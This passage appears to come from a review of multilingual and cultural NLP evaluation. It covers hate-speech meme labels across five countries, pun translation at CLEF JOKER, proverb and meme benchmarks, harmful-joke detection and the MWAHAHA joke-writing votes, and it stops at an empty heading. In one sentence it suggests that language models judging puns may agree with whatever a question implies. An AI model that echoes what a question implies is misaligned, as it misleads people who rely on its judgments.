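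To measure how much of the disagreement is cultural, researchers need labels for the same items from annotators in several countries. They also need to compare two panels from the same country, a comparison missing from the toxicity data.

### The same memes in five countries

For *Multi3Hate*, Bui, von der Wense and Lauscher (2024) took 300 memes with English captions from one website, avoiding wordplay, and translated the captions into German, Spanish, Hindi and Mandarin. Two native speakers checked each translation. At least five people each from the United States, Germany, Mexico, India and China then read the captions in their own language and judged whether each meme was hate speech. The majority in each country decided that country's label.

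On average, annotators from any two countries gave the same label to 74 percent of the memes. The United States and Germany agreed most often, at 78 percent, and the United States and India least often, at 67 percent. Annotators disagreed most on memes about transgender people, where average agreement was 61 percent and the United States and China agreed on only 42 percent. Overall, American annotators labelled 51 percent of the memes as hate speech and Chinese annotators 63 percent.

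Bui and colleagues also drew random groups of five labels from all the countries combined. Two such groups agreed 79 percent of the time on average, so country explains only about 5 points of the average disagreement. By the formula above, a 10-point gain on one group's labels would appear as a gain of 5.8 points on another random group's labels, 4.8 on another country's, and 3.4 when moving between the United States and India. The effect of culture may be somewhat larger, because two panels from a single country might agree more often than two mixed ones, but the study didn't compare them.

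Bui and colleagues asked seven people with ties to both countries to explain why American and Indian annotators had disagreed. About 85 percent of the explanations involved cultural differences such as social norms, and only 10 percent involved ambiguity or personal preference. That probably overstates the role of culture. Random groups disagree on 21 percent of the memes and the two countries on 33 percent, so chance could account for much more than 10 percent of the disagreements. People who know both cultures can often think of a cultural reason for a difference that came from which annotators happened to be chosen.

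The team then tested five models from 2024 that can read images, without training them on the task. In 42 of the 50 combinations of model, meme language and input format, the models matched the American labels best. On the English memes, GPT-4o agreed with 75.8 percent of the American labels, 72.2 percent of the German ones, 69.2 percent of the Mexican ones, 68.7 percent of the Chinese ones and 63.1 percent of the Indian ones. When the captions were in Hindi, it still matched more of the American labels (69.7 percent) than the Indian ones (65.4 percent). Writing the instructions in a country's main language made no significant difference to how well the models matched its labels, and naming the country in the prompt didn't help either.

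American annotators also agreed with one another slightly more than the other panels did, so their labels may contain fewer random errors and be easier for any model to match. That can't be the whole explanation, because Mexican annotators agreed with one another least, yet GPT-4o matched their labels better than those of Indian annotators.

GPT-4o also seems to have departed from the American labels more often on the memes that Germans and Americans labelled differently. It matched 72 percent of the German labels, compared with the roughly 64 percent expected if its departures had been unrelated to the disagreements between the two countries.

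## Puns: meaning tied to the sound of words

A pun depends on a coincidence in one language, where a word has two meanings or two words sound alike, and the sentence makes sense either way. Another language often lacks that coincidence, so a literal translation loses the joke. In a 2025 competition to translate English puns into French, 37.5 percent of the machine translations that a judge checked kept the meaning and contained wordplay. The best system did far better because it wrote new French puns instead of translating the English ones word for word. Training on more languages might help a model use the coincidences that French does have.

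### One form, two meanings

Labadie Tamayo and colleagues contrast two jokes. In one, male ants float and female ants sink because the males are "buoy-ant", which means "able to float" and sounds like "boy ant". The Spanish words for float, boy and ant (*flotar*, *chico* and *hormiga*) sound nothing like one another, so a literal translation loses the pun.

In the other joke, someone asks a person who has clearly arrived whether they are already here. The person replies, "No, I'm just a figment of your imagination." The humour comes from the silly question and the absurd reply, which Spanish can also express, so a literal translation can still be funny.

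Readers need to know English to understand "buoy-ant", but they don't need any other knowledge of a particular community. Even readers who disagree about whether it is funny will agree on its two meanings. Puns therefore help separate the effect of wording from the effects of culture and opinion.

Some puns survive literal translation. Ermakova, Bosser and colleagues (2025), in *Overview of the CLEF 2025 JOKER Task 2*, give the example "I used to be a banker but I lost interest". The French word *intérêt* can also mean curiosity or a payment on a loan, so the joke works in French with hardly any change. Ermakova, Kuzmin and Kamps (2026) point out in *Puns Lost in Translation* that English and French have borrowed words from each other for centuries. Fewer puns would probably survive translation between English and a language that shares less vocabulary with it, such as Finnish or Tamil.

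### The 2025 competition

JOKER is a yearly series of competitions on humour and wordplay at the European evaluation conference CLEF. One of the 2025 tasks was to translate English puns into French while keeping as much of the wordplay and meaning as possible. For training, the organisers supplied 1,405 English puns with 5,838 French translations by professionals. The test had another 1,682 puns with 2,615 reference translations. Annotators marked the words in each reference that carry the double meaning.

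Every pun in the test has at least one reference translation with marked wordplay. The test therefore leaves out any pun that the human translators could not translate with wordplay, and machines would probably do worse on a collection that included those puns.

Nine teams submitted 52 sets of translations. Several teams fine-tuned translation models or general language models on the training puns. One team combined ready-made translators, including Google Translate, with a handmade dictionary of difficult puns. A team from Georgia Tech had language models reason step by step about each pun, using a search for French words related in meaning or sound. Its most complete system also used several language models to score each draft, and requested a new one if the score was too low.

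A native French-speaking master's student who specialises in translating wordplay judged 1,297 translations of 50 of the puns. Of these, 487 contained wordplay and kept the meaning at least partly, which gives the success rate of 37.5 percent. Another 122 kept the meaning without wordplay, and 80 contained wordplay but lost the meaning. The remaining 608 did neither, including 72 that were still in English. Far more translations lost the meaning than lost only the wordplay, perhaps because a literal version of a pun often makes no sense.

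The 1,297 translations evidently exclude repeats, because the counts for each system add up to 2,271. With repeats included, 41 percent succeeded. *Puns Lost in Translation* gives a lower figure, 28 percent, for a slightly smaller set of the 2025 translations, probably because it does not count translations that kept only part of the meaning as successes.

Judging whether a translation contains wordplay seems to be less subjective than judging whether a text is funny. Two students independently labelled 598 translations of 93 puns, and their agreement was 0.90 for wordplay and 0.84 for meaning. (The measure, Gwet's AC1, can be much higher than kappa when one label is common, so these figures are not directly comparable with the low agreement on humour in Croatian tweets.)

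The table shows the judge's results for some of the systems, along with two automatic scores that a later part of this section explains.

| System | Successes / translations judged | Success rate (%) | BLEU | Contains a pun word from a reference (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Georgia Tech, with reviewers | 37 / 42 | 88 | 21.4 | 9.3 |
| Georgia Tech, simple version | 12 / 42 | 29 | 8.2 | 1.1 |
| Argos translator | 26 / 50 | 52 | 40.5 | 6.5 |
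| Google Translate | 25 / 50 | 50 | 40.7 | 6.6 |
| NLLB, fine-tuned on puns | 24 / 50 | 48 | 42.6 | 6.4 |
| MarianMT, fine-tuned on puns | 22 / 50 | 44 | 41.2 | 6.8 |
| Lucie, fine-tuned on puns | 21 / 50 | 42 | 43.3 | 5.4 |

Ordinary translators succeeded on about half of the puns, which suggests that many English puns have a close French counterpart. Models fine-tuned on thousands of translated puns did not clearly outperform them. Fine-tuning can show a model what a good pun translation looks like, but each new pun needs a different French word.

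Both Georgia Tech systems in the table used o4-mini, so the model's general ability doesn't explain the difference between them. A version with the step-by-step reasoning and the word search, but apparently without the reviewers, succeeded on 36 of 42 puns. Most of the improvement therefore came before the reviewing stage.

The organisers reported a 74 percent success rate for the best system because they divided its 37 successes by 50 instead of by the 42 translations the judge saw. Their later paper reports 79 percent for that system on the 2025 puns and 77 percent on a larger set from 2023. The later figures are probably more reliable because they are based on a stricter definition of success, and the 2023 set contains many more puns.

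It is less clear how much machines have improved since 2023. Ermakova and colleagues write that the best 2023 system succeeded on only 6 percent of puns, but according to the later paper, about 17 percent of all the 2023 translations succeeded. An average can't be higher than the best result, so the two figures must use different definitions or sets of puns. The later paper also compares 2023 and 2025 on 307 puns. A selection of 2023 machine translations succeeded 36 percent of the time, and Georgia Tech's 2025 system succeeded 77 percent of the time. This comparison is fairer, although Georgia Tech trained on JOKER data that may have included some of those puns.

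### Easy puns and hard ones

Some puns were much easier to translate than others. Each pun had between 0 and 26 different successful translations, with a median of 9, and a quarter had three or fewer. Because repeats count only once, a pun that every system translated well but identically would look hard by this measure.

The one pun without a successful translation is about owning too many axe-like tools, which "only adze to the confusion". A translation would need the name of a woodworking tool that sounds like a verb meaning "adds". Another pun, about a geneticist who taught students to "mendel" defective genes, had one successful translation, into French. It drops Gregor Mendel, the founder of genetics, and has the students learn to mend their *jeans* and their *gènes* (genes), which sound similar in French.

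A third pun defines "volts" as the dance a person does after an electric shock, which plays on "waltz". The only translation the judge accepted says that, in English, the verb *voltige* means a dance after an electric shock. *Voltige* is a French word for acrobatics, so the sentence plays on "volt", but it is wrong about English and hardly works as a joke. The judge sometimes accepted weak translations like this one.

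The pun in "Chips vendors don't get the dough unless their products sell" relies on "dough" meaning both money and a raw food mixture. Translations of it can succeed or fail in many ways. The first three translations in the table are annotation examples from the 2026 paper, and the last is from the 2025 competition.

| What the French says | In English | Meaning kept | Wordplay |
|---|---|---|---|
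| *ne gagnent pas d'argent* | chip sellers don't earn money | yes | no |
| *ne gagnent pas leur croûte* | chip sellers don't earn their crust | yes | yes |
| *n'obtiennent pas la pâte* | chip sellers don't get the dough | yes | yes |
| *ne font pas de blé* | farmers make no wheat if there is no wheat in the fields | no | yes |

The version with *argent* would be a competent translation of ordinary prose, but it loses the joke. The version with *croûte* replaces dough with crust, a different food word that also has a financial meaning, because "earning one's crust" is a French expression for making a living. The version with *pâte* translates "dough" literally. An annotator accepted it as wordplay, which again seems generous, since *pâte* is not a usual French word for money. *Blé* means both wheat and, informally, money, so the last version is a good French pun, but it changes the subject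 of the joke to farmers.

### What translation scores miss

BLEU, the most common automatic score for translations, counts the words and short phrases a translation shares with one or more reference translations. A pun may depend on a single word, so a translation can lose the joke and still share most of its wording with the reference. Making a new pun may require rewriting the sentence, which lowers the score. The best system in the competition ranked 41st by BLEU among the 50 sets of translations. The system with the highest BLEU score, a version of Lucie, succeeded on 42 percent of the puns.

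*Puns Lost in Translation* tests this more directly. Ermakova, Kuzmin and Kamps took successful translations by professionals and replaced a growing share of them with literal machine translations. The share that people judged successful fell from 100 to 36 percent, but BLEU fell only from 40.4 to 38.0. The score from xCOMET, a model trained to imitate human ratings of translations, stayed within one point. Georgia Tech's translations got a BLEU of only 27.7, though 77 percent of them succeeded.

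The paper proposes a simple alternative, which the organisers had already tried in 2025. It checks whether a translation contains any of the words that carry the double meaning in the reference translations of the same pun. The share of translations that passed fell from 60 to 44 percent as literal translations replaced professional ones, and was 51 percent for Georgia Tech's system. The rank correlation with human success was 0.95, but 11 of the 12 sets of translations came from the same two sources, either mixed or alone, so a score that distinguished the two was likely to correlate highly.

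This check is better for ranking systems than for estimating how often they succeed, because it misses any good pun that no reference translator thought of. Even professional translations passed 60 percent of the time when compared with other people's references. On the 2025 test, where most puns had a single reference, Georgia Tech's best system passed 9 percent of the time.

Language models are also unreliable at detecting puns. The human annotators found wordplay in 37 percent of the 2023 machine translations, while Gemini 3 Flash reported it in 86 percent and GPT-5.1 in 74 percent. Ermakova, Kuzmin and Kamps suggest that the models may tend to agree with whatever the question implies, or may assume that a translation of a pun is also a pun. The second explanation seems less likely because the question about wordplay included only the French text, so a model would have had to recognise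 the English pun behind it to make that assumption.

### Writing a new joke instead of translating the old one

Su, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Psychology-Driven Enhancement of Humour Translation*, give a model more freedom to depart from the original. The model analyses a joke's topic, angle and punchline, translates the analysis instead of the joke, and then writes a joke from it in the target language. They developed the method for jokes such as one about an "Invisibull", which is awkward when translated directly into Chinese.

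On 500 English jokes, the method raised GPT-4 Turbo's humour score in Chinese from 53.2 to 70.5 out of 100. It also helped larger open models but lowered the score of a very small one from 39.8 to 28.7, perhaps because a model has to understand a joke to analyse it usefully.

GPT-4 gave all these scores, and no people rated the jokes. Language models often classify text as a pun when people don't, so the improvement still needs to be checked by people. The scores covered humour, fluency and coherence, but not whether the new joke kept the original's subject, so the French pun about farmers and wheat might have scored well on all three.

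*Searching for Sound-Meaning Collisions* (Taylor, Brikman and Awate, 2026) describes the Georgia Tech team's 2026 entry, which made the search for a new pun an explicit step. The team follows the translation scholar Peter Low, who advised translators to look for a new place where sound and meaning meet, not for an equivalent word. For the "dough" pun, the search would start from the two subjects, money and baking. The system lists French words and expressions related to each subject, then uses a model trained on French pronunciations to find pairs that sound alike. It also searches for similar-sounding words related to only one of the subjects. Language models use the results as suggestions for writing French puns, and other language models choose the best.

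The search found at least one suggestion for 2,064 of 4,061 English puns and none for the other 49.2 percent. Some of those remaining puns may still be possible in French. The filters limit matches of a word with itself, so the search may miss simple cases such as *intérêt*, where one French word has both meanings. The models can also use idioms and other wordplay that a search for similar sounds would not find.

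Taylor and colleagues write that the search matters because the suggestions that lasted through the selection stages were better on average than the rest. Exact matches in sound made up 10.8 percent of all suggestions, but 27.5 percent of those in the winning translations. However, only 3.5 percent of the winning translations used any suggestion. The team's 2025 system, which won with about three quarters or more of its puns successful, found suggestions for only 14 percent of the dataset. The language models must have found most of their French puns without the search.

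### What changed in 2026

For 2026, CLEF's *JOKER* announced Spanish as a second target language for pun translation and a new task on writing humour. By August, Taylor and colleagues had the highest score, 37.8, on the public leaderboard for translating puns from English to French. A single translation by GPT-5.5, without the selection stages, scored almost as high (37.1).

These figures came from an automatic score, before any human judging, so they are not success rates and can't be compared with those from 2025. The leaderboard also favoured cautious translations. The team scored 37.8 when it chose translations for how well they preserved the original joke, but 24.0 when it chose the ones that a model playing a comedian rated funniest. In 2025 the human judge's favourite ranked near the bottom by BLEU, so a high place on an automatic leaderboard is weak evidence of better puns.

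The final choice also depended on which model acted as judge. Gemini 3.1 Pro chose translations by Gemini models 72.4 percent of the time. The order of the candidates affected the choice too, even though the team had shuffled them.

### Training on jokes in several languages first

Entrants in the new humour-writing task received a word and two of its meanings, and had to write one sentence that used both meanings. For example, "bark" is both the sound a dog makes and the outside of a tree. The task supplies the double meaning, and the model has to build a natural, funny sentence around it. That skill could plausibly transfer between languages even though the puns do not.

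A Carnegie Mellon team's entry for the pun task used a form of cross-lingual training. It built on *HumorGen* (Ajayi and Mitra, 2026), in which a large model writes jokes from the viewpoints of six comic characters, such as a cynic and an absurdist, and a smaller model learns from those jokes. According to the university's *HumorGen* model page, the team first fine-tuned Qwen3 models with 14 and 32 billion parameters on general jokes in several languages. It then made separate English, French and Spanish versions, fine-tuning each on pun-writing examples in its own language.

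The languages of the first stage are uncertain. The model page lists English, French and Spanish, but the jokes came from MWAHAHA, a competition in English, Spanish and Chinese (covered in a later section). The French version tests transfer from other languages only if the first stage contained no French jokes. Otherwise, any benefit might come from the French jokes alone.

The model page compares prompting a large model with the six characters to giving it a single instruction to be creative, and compares the fine-tuned models with leading commercial ones. Neither comparison tests the multilingual stage against training on one language alone, so they cannot show whether jokes in other languages helped. To test this, researchers could train one copy of the model on general jokes in several languages and another on the same number of French jokes, give both the same French pun training, and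 have French speakers judge the results.

### A limit that more data cannot remove

French has different words for a dog's bark (*aboiement*) and a tree's bark (*écorce*), so a literal translation of a pun on "bark" fails however much English, Spanish or French the model was trained on. The failure is therefore not evidence that the model learned less from English than it could have.

People get round this limit by changing the pun. *Puns Lost in Translation* lists ten French versions of "Old photographers never die, they just lose their focus". Several use *objectif*, which means both a lens and a goal. Another calls the photographers *vieux flous* ("blurry old men"), one letter away from *vieux fous* ("old fools"). One invents a verb by combining *trépied* (tripod) and *trépasser* (to die). The translators found these by searching the French vocabulary of photography instead of looking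 for a word that means "focus".

Cross-lingual training could still improve the parts of this work that languages share, such as spotting the two meanings in the original and building a sentence that leads the reader from one to the other. But the model also needs a large French vocabulary, including the words' sounds and informal meanings, which it can't learn from English jokes. The JOKER results don't show how much each kind of knowledge contributes, because no team trained matching models on puns in one language and tested them on writing puns in another.

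## Proverbs and memes: what a model has to know

A proverb usually loses less in literal translation than a pun does, but readers may still not know what it means. The words of the Indonesian saying "the rice has become porridge" are clear in English, but few English speakers would know that people say it when damage can't be undone. Memes often depend on background knowledge too, such as which mistakes a cricketer is known for. Recent models explain many proverbs well, though less reliably in regional dialects. Training a model on cultural facts has helped even in languages missing from the training data. It has mostly helped with identifying people, places and things, and very little with memes.

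### Knowing a proverb and understanding it

*Are Multilingual LLMs Culturally-Diverse Reasoners?* (Liu, Koto and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes memorising a proverb from understanding it. Its dataset, MAPS, has 2,313 proverbs and sayings in English, German, Russian, Bengali, Chinese and Indonesian.

To test memorisation, they removed the last word of each proverb and asked the model to supply it, using five differently worded prompts. For the rice proverb, the model was given *Nasi sudah menjadi* and the missing word was *bubur* (porridge). If the model supplied the right word for at least one of the five prompts, they counted the proverb as memorised.

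To test understanding, they put the proverb in a short conversation. One person asks how the boss reacted when the other admitted a mistake. The other replies that it went badly, that explaining did not prevent a penalty, and that "the rice has become porridge". The model then chooses between two interpretations, that the speaker can do nothing to change the boss's reaction (the correct answer) or that the speaker still can.

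A model could get this right without knowing the proverb, because the rest of the reply already sounds hopeless. That may be why memorisation often made little difference. The 13-billion-parameter version of mT0, a multilingual model, understood 86.2 percent of the English proverbs it had memorised and 84.3 percent of the others. In Chinese, the figures were 81.5 and 82.5 percent. Another model, BLOOMZ, did benefit in English, where it understood 77.2 percent of the proverbs it had memorised and 65.1 percent of the others. When Liu and colleagues asked what the speaker did *not* mean, most of the models that had done well on the original question did badly, so some had probably been picking the more plausible answer.

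Liu and colleagues also translated the Chinese proverbs and conversations into English with Google Translate, which made some mistakes, such as turning "three years older" into "third-year university student". After people corrected the translations, the team measured a "culture gap" of 5.7 points for mT0 and 19.4 for Llama 2.

These figures overstate the loss from translation, because they compare the translated Chinese proverbs with a different set of proverbs originally in English. When the same Chinese proverbs were translated, mT0's score fell only from 82.3 to 79.0 percent, a difference of 11 questions out of 334. Llama 2's score rose from 53.6 to 59.3 percent, since it could barely do the task in Chinese.

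### Training on English proverbs

In an appendix to the study, Liu and colleagues report fine-tuning models on about 250 English questions and then testing them in all six languages. The table shows the accuracy of a 3.7-billion-parameter mT0 model. Guessing would give 50 percent. The scores before fine-tuning combine the paper's separate results for literal and figurative proverbs.

| Language tested | Untrained (%) | Trained on English proverbs (%) |
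|---|---|---|
| English | 68.0 | 72.7 |
| German | 67.4 | 67.5 |
| Chinese | 63.2 | 60.6 |
| Russian | 66.9 | 61.5 |
| Indonesian | 70.7 | 60.3 |
| Bengali | 56.2 | 53.8 |

Training on English proverbs seems to have raised the model's scores in English, left them unchanged in German and lowered them in the other four languages. The comparison is rough because the two versions of the model received the questions in different formats, and the trained one was tested on only 150 of the English proverbs. With so few training examples, the model may also have learned quirks of the English questions. Liu and colleagues did not train matching models on Indonesian or Bengali proverbs, so we don't know how much training on those proverbs could have helped.

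### Newer models and harder tests

Multiple-choice questions about proverbs have become easy for newer models. In *MasalBench*, Kalhor and Bahrak (2026) gave eight models 1,000 Persian proverbs in conversations, with four possible meanings for each. The models scored between 90 and 94 percent. In *BRoverbs* (2025), a Portuguese test, commercial models averaged above 95 percent, perhaps because proverbs are easy to recognise in a list of answers.

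Finding an equivalent proverb in another language is harder. The same eight models scored only 65 to 79 percent when Kalhor and Bahrak asked them which of two English proverbs matched a Persian one. The wrong option was meant to resemble the Persian proverb in wording, tone or imagery, so a model that matched surface features would often choose it.

Mensa, Zane and colleagues (2026), in *Easy to Complete, Hard to Choose*, tested 13 models on 100 Italian proverbs. Each model completed between 67 and 96 percent of them. When the team then offered four false endings and the option "None of the other answers", which was always correct, accuracy ranged from 4 to 86 percent. The most common mistake for 12 of the 13 models was choosing a literal paraphrase of the real ending. The paper's English illustration is "at higher volume compared to speech" for "Actions speak...".

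Mensa and colleagues conclude that models rely on memorised patterns rather than deeper understanding. But a model that chooses the paraphrase keeps the literal meaning and ignores the instruction to complete the proverb exactly. The five models that reasoned before answering scored highest, at 65 to 86 percent, which suggests the test depends on careful reading at least as much as on cultural knowledge.

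Asking models to explain a proverb avoids some of these problems. *WISDOM* (Chafik, Lamsiyah and colleagues, 2026) collects almost 40,000 proverbs in 30 languages and regional varieties, most of them Arabic. Native speakers rated the models' English explanations of 310 of them. Gemini 3 Flash averaged 0.79 out of 1 and GPT-5.4 averaged 0.70, while three small open models scored between 0.24 and 0.31. Explanations were better for classical and standard Arabic than for the dialects, and worst for Hindi and Kashmiri. The scores for single languages are uncertain because only about ten proverbs were rated per variety.

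The models almost never produced the proverb that the annotators had chosen as the equivalent in another language, and the best exact-match rate was 1.4 percent. Exact match is a very strict test, because several proverbs can make the same point. "Like father, like son" and "The apple doesn't fall far from the tree" could both be good answers, but only the listed one would count.

### Memes in Bengali, Hindi and English

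In *MemeCULT-1K*, Dipto, Ahamed and colleagues (2026) tested whether models explain memes better when given the missing background. They collected 1,850 memes from Reddit, Facebook and regional meme pages, leaving out explicit, hateful and political ones. They then removed duplicates and illegible images, and three curators checked the rest for cultural relevance. The final set has 335 memes in Bengali, 334 in Hindi and 331 in English, all South Asian. Each language has different memes, unlike in the five-country study of hateful memes.

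For each meme, three annotators independently wrote an explanation in English. Their explanations usually agreed, with an average similarity of 0.78 as measured by SBERT, a program that compares the meanings of sentences. The dataset also includes a short note on each meme's cultural background.

Thirteen models explained each meme in one sentence, first from the image alone and then with the note. Three people rated the explanations from nine of these models on 100 memes per language, scoring fluency, cultural correctness and relevance to the humour from 1 to 5. Gemini 2.5 Pro rated the same nine models on the full set of memes. The table compares the three languages, with ratings averaged over the nine models.

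| | English | Bengali | Hindi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memes that need cultural knowledge (%) | 41.1 | 31.3 | 29.3 |
| Memes that need a person or thing recognised (%) | 21.5 | 9.0 | 21.0 |
| Memes that mix languages (%) | 39.6 | 5.4 | 2.7 |
| Memes that are difficult mainly because of the situation (%) | 26.6 | 71.6 | 58.7 |
| Human rating, image only | 2.94 | 2.45 | 2.85 |
| Human rating, with note | 3.70 | 3.52 | 3.41 |
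| Model judge, image only | 2.78 | 2.14 | 2.78 |
| Model judge, with note | 3.60 | 3.28 | 3.41 |

The English memes needed cultural knowledge most often, yet the models explained them best, so the amount of cultural knowledge required can't explain the low Bengali scores. Weaker models may have had trouble reading Bengali. Gemini 2.5 Flash, one of the stronger models, did almost as well in Bengali (3.75) as in English (3.90) from the image alone. The knowledge labels are also coarse because, like the cultural labels in *Global MMLU*, they don't record how obscure the required knowledge is.

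Ratings rose in every language when the models received the notes, and rose most in Bengali. Some notes give away the joke, so these gains are weaker evidence than they seem that the models lacked background knowledge. According to the note for one cricket meme, the meme is about two named Bangladeshi players making similar mistakes. The human explanations add only that both players broke the stumps before catching the ball. A model can do well on such a meme by rephrasing the note.

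The automatic scores suggest that some models did this. When InternVL3.5-2B, a small open model, had the note, the similarity of its explanations of Bengali memes to the human ones rose from 25.3 to 62.2 out of 100. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored lower, at 56.6, but people rated its explanations 4.25 and the small model's only 2.75.

Dipto and colleagues attributed 63 percent of the Bengali mistakes made by Gemma 3 12B, an open model, to missing knowledge, and notes corrected only 22 percent of these. Gemini 2.5 Pro more often identified the right kind of reference in a meme but named the wrong person, place or event. Such mistakes made up 41 percent of its errors in English and 39 percent in Hindi. Notes corrected only between 5 and 15 percent of Gemma's errors with wordplay, mixed languages and unusual spelling.

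The model judge and the human raters ranked the nine models in a similar order, with a rank correlation of 0.92, but this does not show that they agreed about individual memes. With notes, people rated the Bengali explanations higher than the Hindi ones, while the model judge did the reverse. This may be partly because people rated only a sample. *MemeBench* (2026) is stricter. It checks each explanation against about 12 requirements, covering the image, the people or things in it, the background knowledge and the reasoning, and an explanation succeeds only if it meets them all.

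### Overt and covert harm in jokes

For *Harm or Humor*, the benchmark mentioned earlier of English and Arabic jokes, seven annotators labelled every joke as safe or harmful, then divided the harmful ones into overt and covert. One covert joke compares a wife to a treasure because finding her takes a map and a shovel, and the reader has to work out that she is dead and buried.

The table shows what percentage of harmful written jokes four commercial models detected.

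| Model | English, covert | English, overt | Arabic, covert | Arabic, overt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 87.9 | 90.4 | 71.9 | 85.6 |
| GPT-4o | 78.7 | 79.4 | 47.1 | 65.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.4 | 69.4 | 62.4 | 77.8 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 65.3 | 57.3 | 47.8 | 69.4 |

In Arabic, all four models detected covert harm 14 to 22 points less often than overt harm. In English, the two GPT models detected both about equally well, and the Gemini models detected covert harm better. Missing cultural knowledge could explain the Arabic results, but the Arabic and English jokes were different, so the comparison can't establish that.

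The pattern changes with images. GPT-5.2 detected 88.5 percent of overt harm in English memes but only 49.7 percent of covert harm. In Arabic memes, it detected 47.4 percent of overt harm and 42.0 percent of covert harm. The benchmark paper suggests that models often fail to read or understand the text in Arabic images, which would make them miss overt harm as well.

A high detection rate can also be misleading. ALLaM, a model built for Arabic, detected 92 percent of covert harm in Arabic text, but it also flagged about three quarters of the safe jokes. Some labels are debatable too. The annotators marked a joke about a student who takes Viagra to "study hard" as overtly harmful. It doesn't demean anyone, so a model could understand it perfectly and still call it safe.

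### Can training supply the missing knowledge?

In *Grounding Multilingual Multimodal LLMs With Cultural Knowledge*, Nyandwi, Song and colleagues (2025) tried to teach a model more about the world's cultures. From Wikidata, a public database of facts, they selected people, places, foods and other subjects linked to 42 countries, and found photographs of them. A program turned the facts into question-and-answer pairs in 39 languages, for example about where the person in a picture was born. Language models then made the wording more natural, and models that can read images removed pairs that matched their pictures poorly.

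The team used about 18 million of these questions to train Pangea, an open model with 7 billion parameters that handles images and text in many languages. They mixed in nearly 6 million general examples so that the model would not lose its other skills. The resulting model, CulturalPangea, averaged 60.3 on seven benchmarks, compared with 55.3 for Pangea.

Much of this 5-point gain came from MERLIN, a benchmark that tests whether a model can identify the subject of an image. CulturalPangea's score rose by 15.1 points on MERLIN, but by only 1.6, 2.2 and 3.6 points on the three benchmarks of cultural understanding. The training helped the model recognise things much more than it helped it answer broader cultural questions.

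The gains also varied by topic on ALM-Bench, one of the three cultural benchmarks. The percentages below are relative to Pangea's score on each topic.

| Topic | Improvement (%) |
|---|---|
| Heritage | 11.5 |
| Media | 10.6 |
| Food | 9.2 |
| Architecture | 7.1 |
| Music | 6.2 |
| Memes | 2.3 |
| Religion | 2.1 |
| Festivals | 0.7 |
| Sketches | −0.6 |

The heritage score rose from 64.4 to 71.8. A database can easily record who designed a building or where a dish comes from, but it is less likely to record why people share a certain meme. Nyandwi and colleagues acknowledge that their data do not represent social norms and implicit values well.

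CulturalPangea also improved in 17 languages that were not in its cultural training data, by an average of 3.3 points, close to its 3.6-point gain on ALM-Bench overall. Its score rose from 28.3 to 39.4 in Scots Gaelic and by 10.4 points in Assamese, but by only 0.4 in Filipino. Nyandwi and colleagues suggest that seeing the same subject in several languages helped the model connect its knowledge across languages.

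Training data can cover a culture without including every language its speakers use. For example, the data here left out Assamese and Gujarati but included other Indian languages, such as Tamil and Telugu. The gains therefore suggest that a model can learn a fact in one language and use it in another, but not that learning about one culture teaches it about a different one. Some of the improvement may also come from extra practice at answering questions about images.

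None of these benchmarks measures whether a model understands why something is funny. *Computational Humor with Multimodal LLMs* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on humour in images, reports that training on humour helps models most with surface labels and less with subtle intent. A useful next test would be to have Pangea and CulturalPangea explain the MemeCULT-1K memes without the notes. If factual training helps with humour, CulturalPangea should improve on Pangea more for memes that depend on recognising a person or thing than for memes about everyday situations.

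## Writing jokes in English, Spanish and Chinese: evaluation by human votes

New jokes can't be scored against a correct answer, so the organisers of MWAHAHA, a 2026 joke-writing competition, asked people to vote between pairs of jokes. A commercial model with a simple prompt tied for first place in English, Spanish and Chinese. Two more elaborate entries, which chose their jokes in all three languages using methods based largely on English humour, did about as well. Relying on these methods therefore did no obvious harm in Spanish or Chinese, but nobody tested whether it helped.

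### Headlines and rare words

MWAHAHA ("Models Write Automatic Humor And Humans Annotate") was part of SemEval, the series that also ran the emotion and polarisation competitions described earlier. *SemEval-2026 Task 1* (Castro, Chiruzzo and colleagues, 2026) reports that 309 people registered and 37 teams submitted systems. Besides written jokes, the competition included a contest for captioning moving images, in English only.

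Language models often repeat jokes instead of inventing them. Tikhonov and Ivanov (2026), in *lmfaoooo at SemEval-2026 Task 1*, cite a 2023 experiment in which more than 90 percent of 1,008 jokes from ChatGPT were versions of the same 25. The task's organisers tried to prevent this by giving each system either a news headline to joke about or two words that rarely occur together. SemEval's *MWAHAHA* (2025) explains that these constraints make it hard to find a suitable joke on the web. To take an invented example, a joke containing both "accordion" and "invoice" probably doesn't exist yet, and neither does a joke about this morning's news.

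Despite the constraints, a model can still fit a new headline into a stock joke formula. In *RAGthoven at SemEval-2026 Task 1*, Šuppa, Ondrejová and colleagues (2026) had to forbid their system from starting jokes with phrases like "Nothing says...".

In the final test, 275 of the 300 items in each language gave only a headline, 24 gave a headline and two words, and one gave only two words. A joke had to refer to the headline without copying it, and could be up to 900 characters long in English and Spanish, or 300 in Chinese. The results therefore apply to short topical jokes, and we can infer little from them about puns or stories.

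The organisers supplied no scored jokes, so teams had no examples of what the voters liked. They could use any public data or model.

### How people voted

Voters saw two jokes written for the same item and chose the funnier one. The website was modelled on Chatbot Arena, where visitors compare answers from two chatbots. Anyone could vote except people who had entered systems, and the organisers also paid annotators from Prolific, a recruitment site for research studies. Voting ran from 3 to 21 February 2026. Chiruzzo (2026), in *Submission List, Annotation, and Paper Submission*, told the teams that the leaderboard would stay hidden until voting ended because a surge of votes could change it.

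A vote shows which joke the voter found funnier, not whether they found either one funny. Voters could skip a pair, and skipped pairs didn't count, so we can't tell from the results how often voters found neither joke funny.

The organisers turned the votes into ratings with the Bradley-Terry model, which estimates how likely one system is to beat another from the difference between their ratings. On the scale used for chess ratings, the formula is:

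P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R(j) − R(i)) / 400))

Here R(i) and R(j) are the two systems' ratings. A program looks for the ratings that make the recorded votes most likely. In Spanish, the RAGthoven entry scored 1182 and the organisers' baseline scored 1140. If the competition used the standard chess scale, this 42-point lead means that the chance of a voter preferring RAGthoven's joke to the baseline's is 1 / (1 + 10^(−42/400)), or about 56%.

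The organisers calculated 95 percent intervals for the ratings by bootstrapping, which means drawing many random samples from the votes and recalculating the ratings for each one. A system's rank is one more than the number of systems significantly better than it, so several systems can share a rank.

Under this rule, a system can rank above one with a higher rating. In a trial round, whose ratings appear in the organisers' *Results of the Eval Trial phase* (2025), one English system was rated 1021 and came fourth, while another was rated 1020 and came second. The lower-rated system had a wider interval, so fewer rivals were clearly above it. A good rank can therefore partly reflect uncertainty about how good a system is.

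### The final ratings

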